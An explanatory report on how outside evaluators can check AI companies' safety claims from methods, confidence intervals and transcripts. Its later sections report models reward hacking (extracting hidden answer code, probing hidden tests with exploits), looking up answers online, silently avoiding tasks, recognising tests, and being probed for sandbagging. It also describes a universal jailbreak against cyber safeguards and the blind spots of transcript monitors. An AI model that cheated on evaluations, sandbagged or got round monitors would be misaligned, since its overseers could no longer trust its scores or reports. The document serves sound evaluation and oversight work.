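# Does sharing internal evaluation transcripts and methods with outside evaluators help verify AI companies' safety claims?

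## What evidence lies behind a company's safety claim, and how much of it can outsiders see?

AI companies test each new model before releasing it, partly to see how useful it is and partly to see whether it could help someone cause serious harm. They base safety claims on these tests. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model's capabilities, its behaviour or the safeguards around it keep some risk below a stated level. Companies rely on these claims when they decide to release a model, and publish them alongside it in a system card (also called a model card or model report), which can run to two hundred pages.

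Most of the evidence comes from internal evaluations, which are tests that the company designs, runs and scores itself. The company also announces the results and earns money from the release. Outside evaluators can check some of this evidence if the company lets them see its records. The records that matter most here are methodologies and transcripts. A methodology is an account of how the company built, ran and scored a test. A transcript is a record of everything the model read, wrote and did in one run of the test.

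### Tracing one claim back

When a company announces that its new model is "below our threshold for biological risk", the claim rests on a threshold, a set of tests, many runs of those tests, the scores, and someone's interpretation of the scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September 2026, gives enough detail to follow a real case.

The company defines the threshold behind its safety claim. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and neither definition includes a number. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as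 having CB-1 capabilities and relies on safeguards to contain the risk, but judges that the model falls short of CB-2. The claim "below our threshold" therefore applies only to CB-2, and a summary that doesn't name the threshold can be accurate and still mislead readers.

Nobody can test directly for either threshold, since that would mean making a weapon, so Anthropic used substitutes. Experts in biological and chemical defence tried to plan attacks with the model and rated how much it helped. Teams of biologists and AI specialists worked on a defensive problem under a time limit. Both exercises apply to CB-1 and CB-2, while each automated test applies to only one. For CB-1, the model planned how to acquire a pathogen, answered virology questions and tried to evade DNA screening, the check that gene-synthesis firms run on orders. For CB-2, it predicted how genetic sequences would function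 and designed new ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its screening test may measure the wrong thing, because the automatic marking can fail designs that might work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus. It plans to retire the test.

A score also depends on the model's version, its safeguards, its harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and retries) and the elicitation, meaning the effort that testers put into drawing out its best performance. In biology, refusals can hide what a model is able to do, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that can't. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the safeguards that make a model refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this does not significantly affect its conclusions. A reader of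 the card will struggle to tell which version produced which number, because Anthropic writes in its summary of findings that all the evaluations ran on the final snapshot, but two pages later describes using the earlier one.

Test scores are the next kind of evidence, and the examples here come from the tests for CB-1. On two long tasks in which a model plans how to acquire a pathogen, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic had set the threshold for "notable" capability at 0.80. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts average 0.221. Anthropic had recently changed its version of VCT to suit newer models, and the change reversed the order of two older ones. Claude Opus 5 beats Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version and loses by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic considers these differences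 too small to matter for CB-1. That is probably right for VCT, where every model scores more than twice the expert average, but a shift of the same size could put the 0.81 score below the 0.80 threshold.

The format of a test can also hide a real change. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI reported the same VCT score, 59 percent, for its o3 model and for the earlier o1. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, which asks for every correct answer and is much harder. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI may not have chosen its format to flatter the results. Still,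 a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

No score settles the CB-2 question, so Anthropic relies on weaknesses that testers noticed, including few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take real expertise to catch. Anthropic writes that, "in our estimation", these weaknesses keep the model from replacing scarce specialists. The biology experts' ratings fit that view well, with a median of 2 out of 4 for the help the model provided, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. The timed exercise, on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus, fits it less well. Graders could not reliably tell the work of general biologists with AI help from that of specialists with the same help, and the strongest generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely closed the gap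 with specialists in that scenario, though specialists kept a modest edge in spotting technical details. A more worried reader could give more weight to that exercise and less to the weaknesses.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the system card for the model's successor. Mowshowitz agrees that the newer model did not cross CB-2, but calls such judgements "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

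Finally, the company decides what to publish. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist of what a reader needs to judge a chemical or biological benchmark. They warn that a company that publishes only the results it got with safeguards switched on makes its model look less dangerous than it may be once someone bypasses them. Reed and colleagues then applied the checklist to three of the more detailed reports of spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three. None of the companies published an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. For VCT, Google gave confidence intervals but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. (A confidence interval is a range, computed from the sample, that shows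 how far chance alone could have moved a score.) Reporting has since improved in places. For example, Anthropic's 2026 card gives both confidence intervals and human scores for VCT.

### What the records contain

The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues doubles as a description of a good methodology. It asks for:

- the threat that the test is about, and the results that would rule the danger in or out;
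- the number and type of questions, an example with an answer, and how people or software graded the responses;
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation;
- the scores, with the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty;
- a comparison with human performance, including who the humans were;
- the steps from the numbers to the conclusion, any notable disagreement about them, and how long staff had to weigh the results before release.

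All of this describes the test as a whole, whereas a transcript covers a single attempt. In an invented test of office work, a model gets a folder with a year of a bakery's orders and has to find the month with the highest sales of rye bread. The transcript opens with the settings (the model version, a thirty-minute limit and a tool for running commands), followed by the instructions. The model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it acts, comes next and includes a plan to look at the file's layout before counting anything. The model then sends a command to print the first few lines, and the transcript records the command and its output. The model writes a small program to add up the sales, but it stops with an error because some dates put the day first and others the month. The model treats all the dates as day-first, runs the program again, gets October, saves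 "October" as its answer and adds a closing message that it has checked the result. A scoring script compares the answer with the correct one and records a pass.

All this adds one more pass to the company's results table. Only the transcript records the guess about the dates and shows that the check never took place.

### Reviewing, testing and publishing

Talk of "external testing" often runs together activities that give outsiders very different things.

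In a record review, evaluators read evidence that the company has already produced. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, to estimate the worst a malicious user might achieve. Over several weeks, it showed outside assessors its methods and evaluation records, and it changed the procedure in response to some of their comments. OpenAI said it did not ask them to repeat the experiment because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure or skills to do so. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR similarly read an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report and sample data from the company's alignment tests.

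Independent testing produces new evidence because evaluators apply their own tasks and methods to a model the company lets them access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let several groups read the chain of thought. Evaluators who test a model are not limited to the questions the company chose, as reviewers of its records are. However, a good result on an evaluator's test does not show whether the company ran its own tests properly.

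Publication puts records in front of everyone, including rival companies and people with bad intentions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing some material to evaluators alone: part of it could help malicious actors, and part, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The gap between what a reviewer reads and what the public reads can be wide. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. (Redaction is the removal of passages before a wider audience sees a document.)

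A handful of organisations do most of the outside work that the following sections describe:

- METR is a nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete, and that reviews companies' own risk assessments.
- Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds software for searching and analysing large collections of transcripts.
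- SecureBio works on biological risks and developed the virology test that appears in so many system cards.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, though AISI regards the science as too young for such tests to certify that a system is safe.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recounts that these organisations often used to test the finished model, shortly before its release. In autumn 2026 several companies committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to some of its internal records and systems. Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a METR team such access. Because an embedded evaluator can both read records and run tests, it is more important to say which of the two a given finding is based on.

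### Three levels of disclosure

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access that a company could give an evaluator to its internal evaluations. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the invented bakery test.

| Level | What the company provides | In the bakery test |
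|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Assertions about its tests, for example yes-or-no answers on whether any results conflict | "Yes, our own tests agree with yours." |
| Substantial | Methodology, sample size, confidence intervals, and how much of the relevant ground the test covers | 200 office tasks, one attempt each, 84 percent passed, 95% interval roughly 79 to 89 percent |
| Comprehensive | Full internal reports with methods, thresholds and results; red-teaming transcripts; analyses of how well safeguards work | All of the above, plus the run with the muddled dates |

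A minimal disclosure is an attestation, a formal statement by the company that something is true, which the evaluator accepts without seeing the evidence. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An attestation has value because a company takes a risk by lying in writing, but it does not help an evaluator find a mistake the company has missed. With substantial disclosure, the evaluator can examine the test's design and the arithmetic. Comprehensive disclosure includes the test runs themselves, and Charnock and colleagues expect it to help evaluators verify reported results and spot incorrect methods. Full transcripts could show whether a low score came from a real limit of the model or from too little effort in testing.

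They consider the substantial level clearly within reach for the leading companies and the comprehensive level more experimental. They worked from public information in January 2026 and acknowledge that actual practice may differ. It did differ in at least one respect, because METR had already read some of Anthropic's raw sample data in 2025. They also point out that fuller records are of little use to an evaluator who has only a few days to read them.

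Fuller disclosure increases the risk of a leak or of misuse by an evaluator. Detailed transcripts can contain hazardous information, meaning true information that could help someone cause serious harm. Charnock and colleagues give as examples specific pathogens, scaffolding methods (ways of building the software around a model) and weaknesses in safeguards. Each step up the table makes a claim easier to check but increases the harm that a leak or misuse could do. The risk also depends on the test. Anyone could read the bakery transcript without harm, but in the transcript that would best show whether Mythos 5.1 earned its 0.87, a model works out, step by step, how to acquire a pathogen.

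## What can an outsider check from the methods and confidence intervals alone?

Companies can often share their methods and confidence intervals without revealing anything as sensitive as a transcript about acquiring a pathogen. An outsider can use them to judge whether a test could support a claim and whether the score is precise enough to do so. For example, if a company says its model can't carry out a long cyberattack, but every attempt in its test stopped after a few minutes, an outsider can tell without a transcript that the evidence is too weak.

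### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three claims that readers often draw from the same score. A capability claim is about the best a model can do, so testers should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably put together. A comparison claim is that one system outperforms another, so testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either a common harness or a standard set chosen beforehand. A safeguard claim is that a system's protections hold up, so testers should try the strongest attack that someone with stated resources could credibly mount.

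A result can support one of these claims and be poor evidence for another. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves important context as a session gets longer. Testing two models in the same harness without compaction might compare them fairly, but it would understate what GPT-5.5 can do.

Safeguard tests have the same weakness. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, its experts found a universal jailbreak, one attack pattern that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied the pattern from turn to turn. A company that tested its safeguards just by typing in forbidden questions could claim only that they resist simple prompting. OpenAI also warns of the opposite mistake, in which testers use so many resources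 that they overstate the risk from the attackers the claim is about.

### Version, harness and budget

A reviewer can compare the version the company tested with the one it released. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies that tested an earlier snapshot to estimate how its abilities differ from the final model's. They also ask how far refusals affected the results. A reviewer learns more from seeing scores both with and without safeguards, because the version without them does not always show the worst case. In two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher. Retraining a model to stop refusing may also make it less capable.

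The harness can change how safely a model behaves as well as how much it can do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models in a harness that splits a job into parts and merges the results, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The share of safe answers was 1 to 38 percentage points lower than without the harness, depending on the model. If a company tested the bare model but sells it inside such a harness, a reviewer knows to distrust the score but can't tell from the methodology how far off it is.

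The budget limits how much work a model can do on one attempt. Testers usually count it in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on a simulated network in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do, and any claim that it "can't" do something needs to allow for that.

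AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why a tight token budget understates what a model can do. The longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens a model tends to need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete cyber tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours 80 percent of the time. With 50 million tokens, they could do the same for tasks of roughly 14 hours.

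Scores also depend on how a model may use its token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on tests of software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other they got only an acknowledgement. Repeated submission improved scores on every test, while feedback helped most on a software test and a test of expert knowledge. A reviewer therefore needs the methodology to include the number of submissions as well as the budget.

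More compute doesn't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, so it would be a mistake to apply the 59 percent figure to a written biology test. The best evidence is a set of scores at several budgets. If the scores stop rising as the budget grows, a low score is more convincing, at least for that harness.

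### Attempts, scoring, baselines and thresholds

The number of attempts matters most when success is rare. Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* that Anthropic's model completed a whole simulated attack in three of ten attempts. Those successes show that the model can do it, but they give only a rough idea of how often, since the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 11 to 60 percent. Ten failures in ten attempts would be weak evidence that a model can't complete the attack, because a model that succeeds 26 percent of the time will still fail all ten in about one test in twenty.

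A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure it. If each attempt costs $50 and one in fifty works, a success costs $2,500 on average, which is cheap for a serious cyberattack.

A reviewer can learn from the scoring rule what counts as a pass. A model that solves a task 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, and either number could appear in a report as its "success rate". If software marks the answers, the reviewer also needs to know how closely its marks match those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues point to evidence that models used as markers can recognise answers from models in their own family and score them more generously.

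A human baseline helps a reviewer interpret a model's score, provided that the people and the model took the same test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test. A reviewer should also ask how much time the people had and whether they had a reason to try hard, since a human score lowered by haste or lack of effort makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

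Finally, a threshold is much more useful if the company set it before seeing the score. Otherwise, the company could see a result of 54 percent and then decide that the danger starts at 60. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether the company told the public or a credible third party in advance which scores would change its conclusion. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and that Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. They would like companies to also explain which combinations of results would change the overall verdict. Companies may have good reasons for judging the evidence as a whole, but outsiders then have little to check the verdict against.

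### What a confidence interval adds

Suppose a company has set a threshold of 50 percent on a test of dangerous tasks, and its model scores 40 percent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the larger set. When the model either passes or fails each task, the standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate, is:

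SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a score of 40 percent on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points, and the interval is 40 percent plus or minus 9.6 points.

This formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often aren't. A tester may write five questions about one laboratory procedure, and a model that understands the procedure will tend to get all five right. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that accounts for related tasks passing or failing together. If every cluster has m tasks, and the scores on any two tasks in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the correction multiplies the standard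 error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For clusters of five with a correlation of 0.5, that is √3, or about 1.73, so the 100 tasks give only about as much information as 33 independent ones.

| Test on which the model scores 40% | Standard error | 95% interval | Is the whole interval below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent tasks | 4.9 points | about 30 to 50% | Yes, just (it ends at 49.6%) |
| 50 independent tasks | 6.9 points | 26 to 54% | No |
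| 100 tasks in clusters of five, correlation 0.5 | 8.5 points | 23 to 57% | No |

The score is the same in every row, but only the first row supports the claim that the model is below the threshold, and only narrowly. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80. By the same arithmetic, if that score were a simple pass rate, Anthropic would need almost 6,000 independent tasks to put the whole confidence interval above the threshold.

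The effect of clustering varies a lot between real tests. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but added only about 10 percent on another reading test. A reviewer can't guess the correction from the number of questions alone, so the company has to say how it grouped the questions.

Repeated runs can mislead in a similar way. A company that runs 50 tasks ten times each has 500 results but still only 50 tasks. Putting 500 into the formula gives an interval of 36 to 44 percent. But if the model passes and fails the same tasks every time, the extra runs add nothing, and the right interval is still 26 to 54 percent. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question first and calculating the error from those averages.

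For most of these checks, a reviewer needs the score on each question as well as the total. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, works from a table of individual questions. The same table makes comparisons between models more precise. In an example from ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation and industry department, one model gets 83 of 100 questions right and another gets 87. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the confidence interval for the difference would run from 6 points in favour of the first model to 14 in favour of the second. If they had answered the same questions, and their results had a correlation of 0.5, it would run from 3 points in favour of the first to 11 in favour of the second. The narrower interval still includes zero, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

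### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks were chosen and how the model answered them, but not for errors that affect every run in the same way. With 10,000 tasks, the interval around a score of 40 percent would shrink to between 39 and 41 percent, but the score would still be too low if the harness lacked a tool the model needed.

Broken tasks can change the conclusion. Suppose 15 of the original 100 tasks were impossible because a file was missing. The model then passed 40 of the 85 tasks it could have passed, or 47 percent, with an interval of 36 to 58 percent. Because that interval includes 50 percent, the claim that had just cleared the 50 percent threshold no longer does.

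Contamination usually raises the score. It happens when a model has seen the questions or answers in its training data, or can find them online during the test. When a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, contamination errs on the side of caution, while weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe. When a high score is the reassuring result, weak elicitation is the cautious error and contamination can hide the danger. For example, a model trained on the exact prompts in a safety test may refuse all of them and still comply with a new request. A reviewer can learn from the methods when the company wrote its questions, whether it published them, and whether the model could browse. ISED also recommends keeping part of each test private, so that evaluators can compare scores on the public and private parts.

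A badly chosen test is harder to spot from a short description. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to reason and plan, because the report gave no example. A confidence interval around the score would not have helped them. The formula for the interval also fits safeguard tests poorly, because it assumes randomly drawn tasks, while an attacker looks for a request that works.

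An outsider who sees only the methods and confidence intervals cannot rule out that a model took a shortcut to the answer, or recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

### How much companies report

McCaslin and colleagues' checklist, STREAM (*A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports*), has 28 criteria, though some are alternatives, so fewer apply to any one test. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. On uncertainty, for example, a confidence interval earns half a point, and adding the number of runs earns the other half. On elicitation, a list of methods earns half a point, and a full point requires details such as how the company designed its prompts and the most tokens or time it allowed.

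STREAM lets companies withhold sensitive details. A company can publish a sample question with the pathogen and key steps blacked out, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. It can also leave out a detail without losing marks if it shows that detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes the body's statement in the report. This is stronger than the company's own attestation because an independent body has seen the evidence, but the public still has to trust that body.

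McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades the reporting of a test, not the quality of the test. A company could describe a very poor evaluation in full and score well. The hope is that outsiders would then notice how poor it was.

Reed and colleagues scored the three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. At least one company partly or fully met every criterion except seven, so much of the improvement could come from the companies copying one another. All three scorers had helped write STREAM, though they invited the companies' safety teams to dispute the scores. The reports also came out before STREAM existed.

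OpenAI now recommends that outside evaluators make similar disclosures. It wants their reports to state the claim, the content of the tasks, the exact system tested, the elicitation methods, the checks for anything that could distort the score, and the budget, including tokens, turns, retries, time and cost. A reviewer could reasonably ask a company for the same details about its internal tests.

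Newer figures on general benchmarks suggest that such details are still rare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and looked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the scores they examined. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, they had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' records contained 16.6 percent of the settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some gaps may come from how the database gathers results, since it could easily miss a setting buried in a long system card. Still, no record of an AI agent test included the limits on the run, so a reader could not tell whether the model had failed the task or reached one of those limits.

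## What does a transcript show that a score hides?

A score treats a pass as showing that the model can do the task and a failure as showing that it can't, and someone who reads the transcripts can check whether that is right. A model may have passed because it found the answer key, or failed because a file was missing, and a table of results wouldn't show either cause. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says that the average pass rates the institute usually reports are useful but can obscure important details. Those averages summarize thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages.

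### Correcting a score from the transcripts

Suppose a company claims that its model is "well below" a danger threshold of 50 percent because it passed only 30 of 100 tasks. A reviewer reads all 100 transcripts and finds that five of the passes were reward hacks, in which the model got credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Of the 70 failures, 10 came from broken tasks that nobody could have completed, and in another 20 the model refused to try. That leaves 25 real passes and 40 real failures.

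| How the reviewer counts the runs | Passes | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the company reported them | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Hacks and refusals as failures, broken tasks left out | 25 | 90 | 28% |
| Hacks as failures, broken tasks and refusals left out | 25 | 70 | 36% |
| Hacks as failures, refusals as passes, broken tasks left out | 45 | 90 | 50% |

The last row is an extreme case, since the model may also be unable to do the tasks it refused. Still, the model could be at the threshold, and nobody could have seen that from the company's confidence interval of about 21 to 39 percent. Reading more transcripts won't show whether it is. The company would have to rerun the 20 refused tasks on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and without the transcripts nobody would have known to ask for that.

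Counting the five hacks as failures is also a choice, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without one. If that was true all five times, the top of the range rises to 50 of 90, or 56 percent.

### Shortcuts and leaked answers

Reward hacking raises a score. Its effect is easiest to see in METR's estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR describes how it checks for hacks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and decide which to rescore.

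METR initially estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, human reviewers found that some of the successes were reward hacks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them. Someone who saw only the first estimate would not have known that it depended on reward hacks.

METR (2026) could not repair the score so neatly for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

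- about 11 hours if they counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule (95% interval 5 to 40 hours);
- 71 hours if METR left them out (13 to 11,400 hours);
- more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

Leaving them out produced such a wide interval because it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In this case, the transcripts kept METR from trusting a bad estimate but did not help it produce a better one.

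Contamination also raises scores, and a transcript can show a model looking up an answer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own test records for such cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found that GPT-5 had solved a challenge with an answer from the internet three times, and o3 once. At least 0.3 percent of all CAISI's Cybench runs succeeded through cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, models cheated successfully in at least 0.1 percent of runs by looking up later versions of the code that already contained the fix.

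Rates that low would not change a safety claim, but they vary widely with the test. CAISI also cites an experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. A transcript helps less when a model memorised the answer during training, because it contains no search for the answer. OpenAI suggests testing whether the model can reproduce details of a task before working on it.

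### Failures that are not inability

Refusals and broken tasks usually lower a capability score. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) report that their own Cybench scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the failed runs. In several, the model had refused a key step, often calling it "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway.

An initial search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals that the models had phrased differently. A language model then sorted each transcript into one of four groups: the agent earnestly tried, it refused in part but still made progress, it avoided the task without saying so, or it persistently refused and never attempted the task. Silent avoidance is the most misleading because the model appears to be working but makes no progress.

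The conditions of a run can have the same effect. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, even though both used the same harness. Transluce found from the transcripts that the newer model timed out in 49 percent of its runs, compared with 29 percent for the older one, and concluded that these time-outs caused the drop. Whether time-outs should count as failures depends on the claim. They matter to a customer who needs an answer within the limit, but not to an attacker who can let the model keep running.

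### Did the model hold back?

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, also lowers its capability score. Evaluation awareness can raise or lower a score. A model that recognises a test might hold back if the test measures dangerous skills, or behave better than it would in ordinary use if the test measures honesty.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. It gave the model reason to believe that a high score could lead its developers to remove the skill being tested or block the model's release, which gave it an incentive to score below 50 percent. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6 percent of the questions correctly anyway, and it got everything right on two other sets of sandbagging questions. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

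The model's reasoning made the result less reassuring. In 52 percent of the samples with the incentive and 0 percent of those without it, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). In some samples, the model called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". The incentive seems to have revealed that this was a test, and the model may have answered honestly because it knew what Apollo was looking for.

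The other 48 percent of the samples are better evidence, because the model showed little or no sign in them of recognising the test. Only 0.4 percent of all answers were wrong, so accuracy in those samples must also have been above 99 percent. That weakens the suspicion that GPT-5.5 was honest only when it recognised a test, unless it recognised the test in those samples too and didn't write it down.

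Figures for evaluation awareness are hard to compare between reports. OpenAI's system card gives 22.1 percent for GPT-5.5 across all of Apollo Research's tests. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo later measured 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 percent for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The two GPT-5.5 figures may differ because of the checkpoint, the mix of tests or the instructions to the model that graded the transcripts. Those instructions can matter. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo revised its awareness figures for GPT-5 after improving its prompts and statistical analysis.

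### Reading thousands of transcripts

A reviewer can read 100 transcripts in full, but a company may produce thousands for a single model, so evaluators now use AI to read most of them. Two widely used tools are Transluce's Docent and Inspect Scout, which is open source and was built by AISI and the company Meridian Labs. With Docent, a reviewer can ask in plain words why an agent keeps failing and get back a report. Docent also helps turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed rules, which a language model then applies to every run, and it lets reviewers label runs themselves. Inspect Scout runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts at once. Each looks for one kind of behaviour, either by matching words or by asking a language model.

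CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three AI models review each transcript. Each reviewer also gets the original score and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. It reports any cheating it finds, points to the relevant messages, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a case if the average confidence is at least 5. CAISI found that the reviewers were more reliable when they also had the intended solution to each task. Because future models could learn published solutions, CAISI suggests sharing them only on request.

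Dubois and colleagues report that AI reviewers sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, refuse to analyse a transcript, or cite content that isn't there. The reviewers also tend to overlook things in the middle of long transcripts. Asking them to cite the exact passage helps reduce false alarms but doesn't help them catch what they miss.

A scanner's misses are harder to find than its false alarms. In an invented batch of 1,000 transcripts, 20 contain a reward hack, and a scanner catches 80 percent of the hacks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the clean runs. It flags 16 hacks and about 20 clean runs, so a person who checks the flagged transcripts will quickly notice the false alarms. The four missed hacks are among the 964 transcripts that nobody plans to open. If the reviewer reads 100 of those at random, the chance of finding any of the four is only about 35 percent. Dubois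 and colleagues therefore recommend checking a sample of unflagged runs as well as flagged ones.

Labels that seem safe can still include a fair number of errors. METR (2025) compiled MALT, a set of agent runs for testing how well monitors detect reward hacking, sandbagging and similar behaviour. People reviewed 2,690 of the runs by hand. METR believed another 8,229 were harmless but had not checked them thoroughly, and it estimated that 6 percent of those labels, roughly 490, were wrong. It reported monitor results only for the fully reviewed runs.

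An error rate for one behaviour is also weak evidence of the error rate for another. Dubois and colleagues note that AI reviewers look promising at detecting explicit signs of reward hacking, but their performance varies with the context and with how subtle the signs are. If a company tells an evaluator that its scanner found no sandbagging, the evaluator needs to know how often that scanner finds sandbagging when it is there.

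### The Hugging Face investigation

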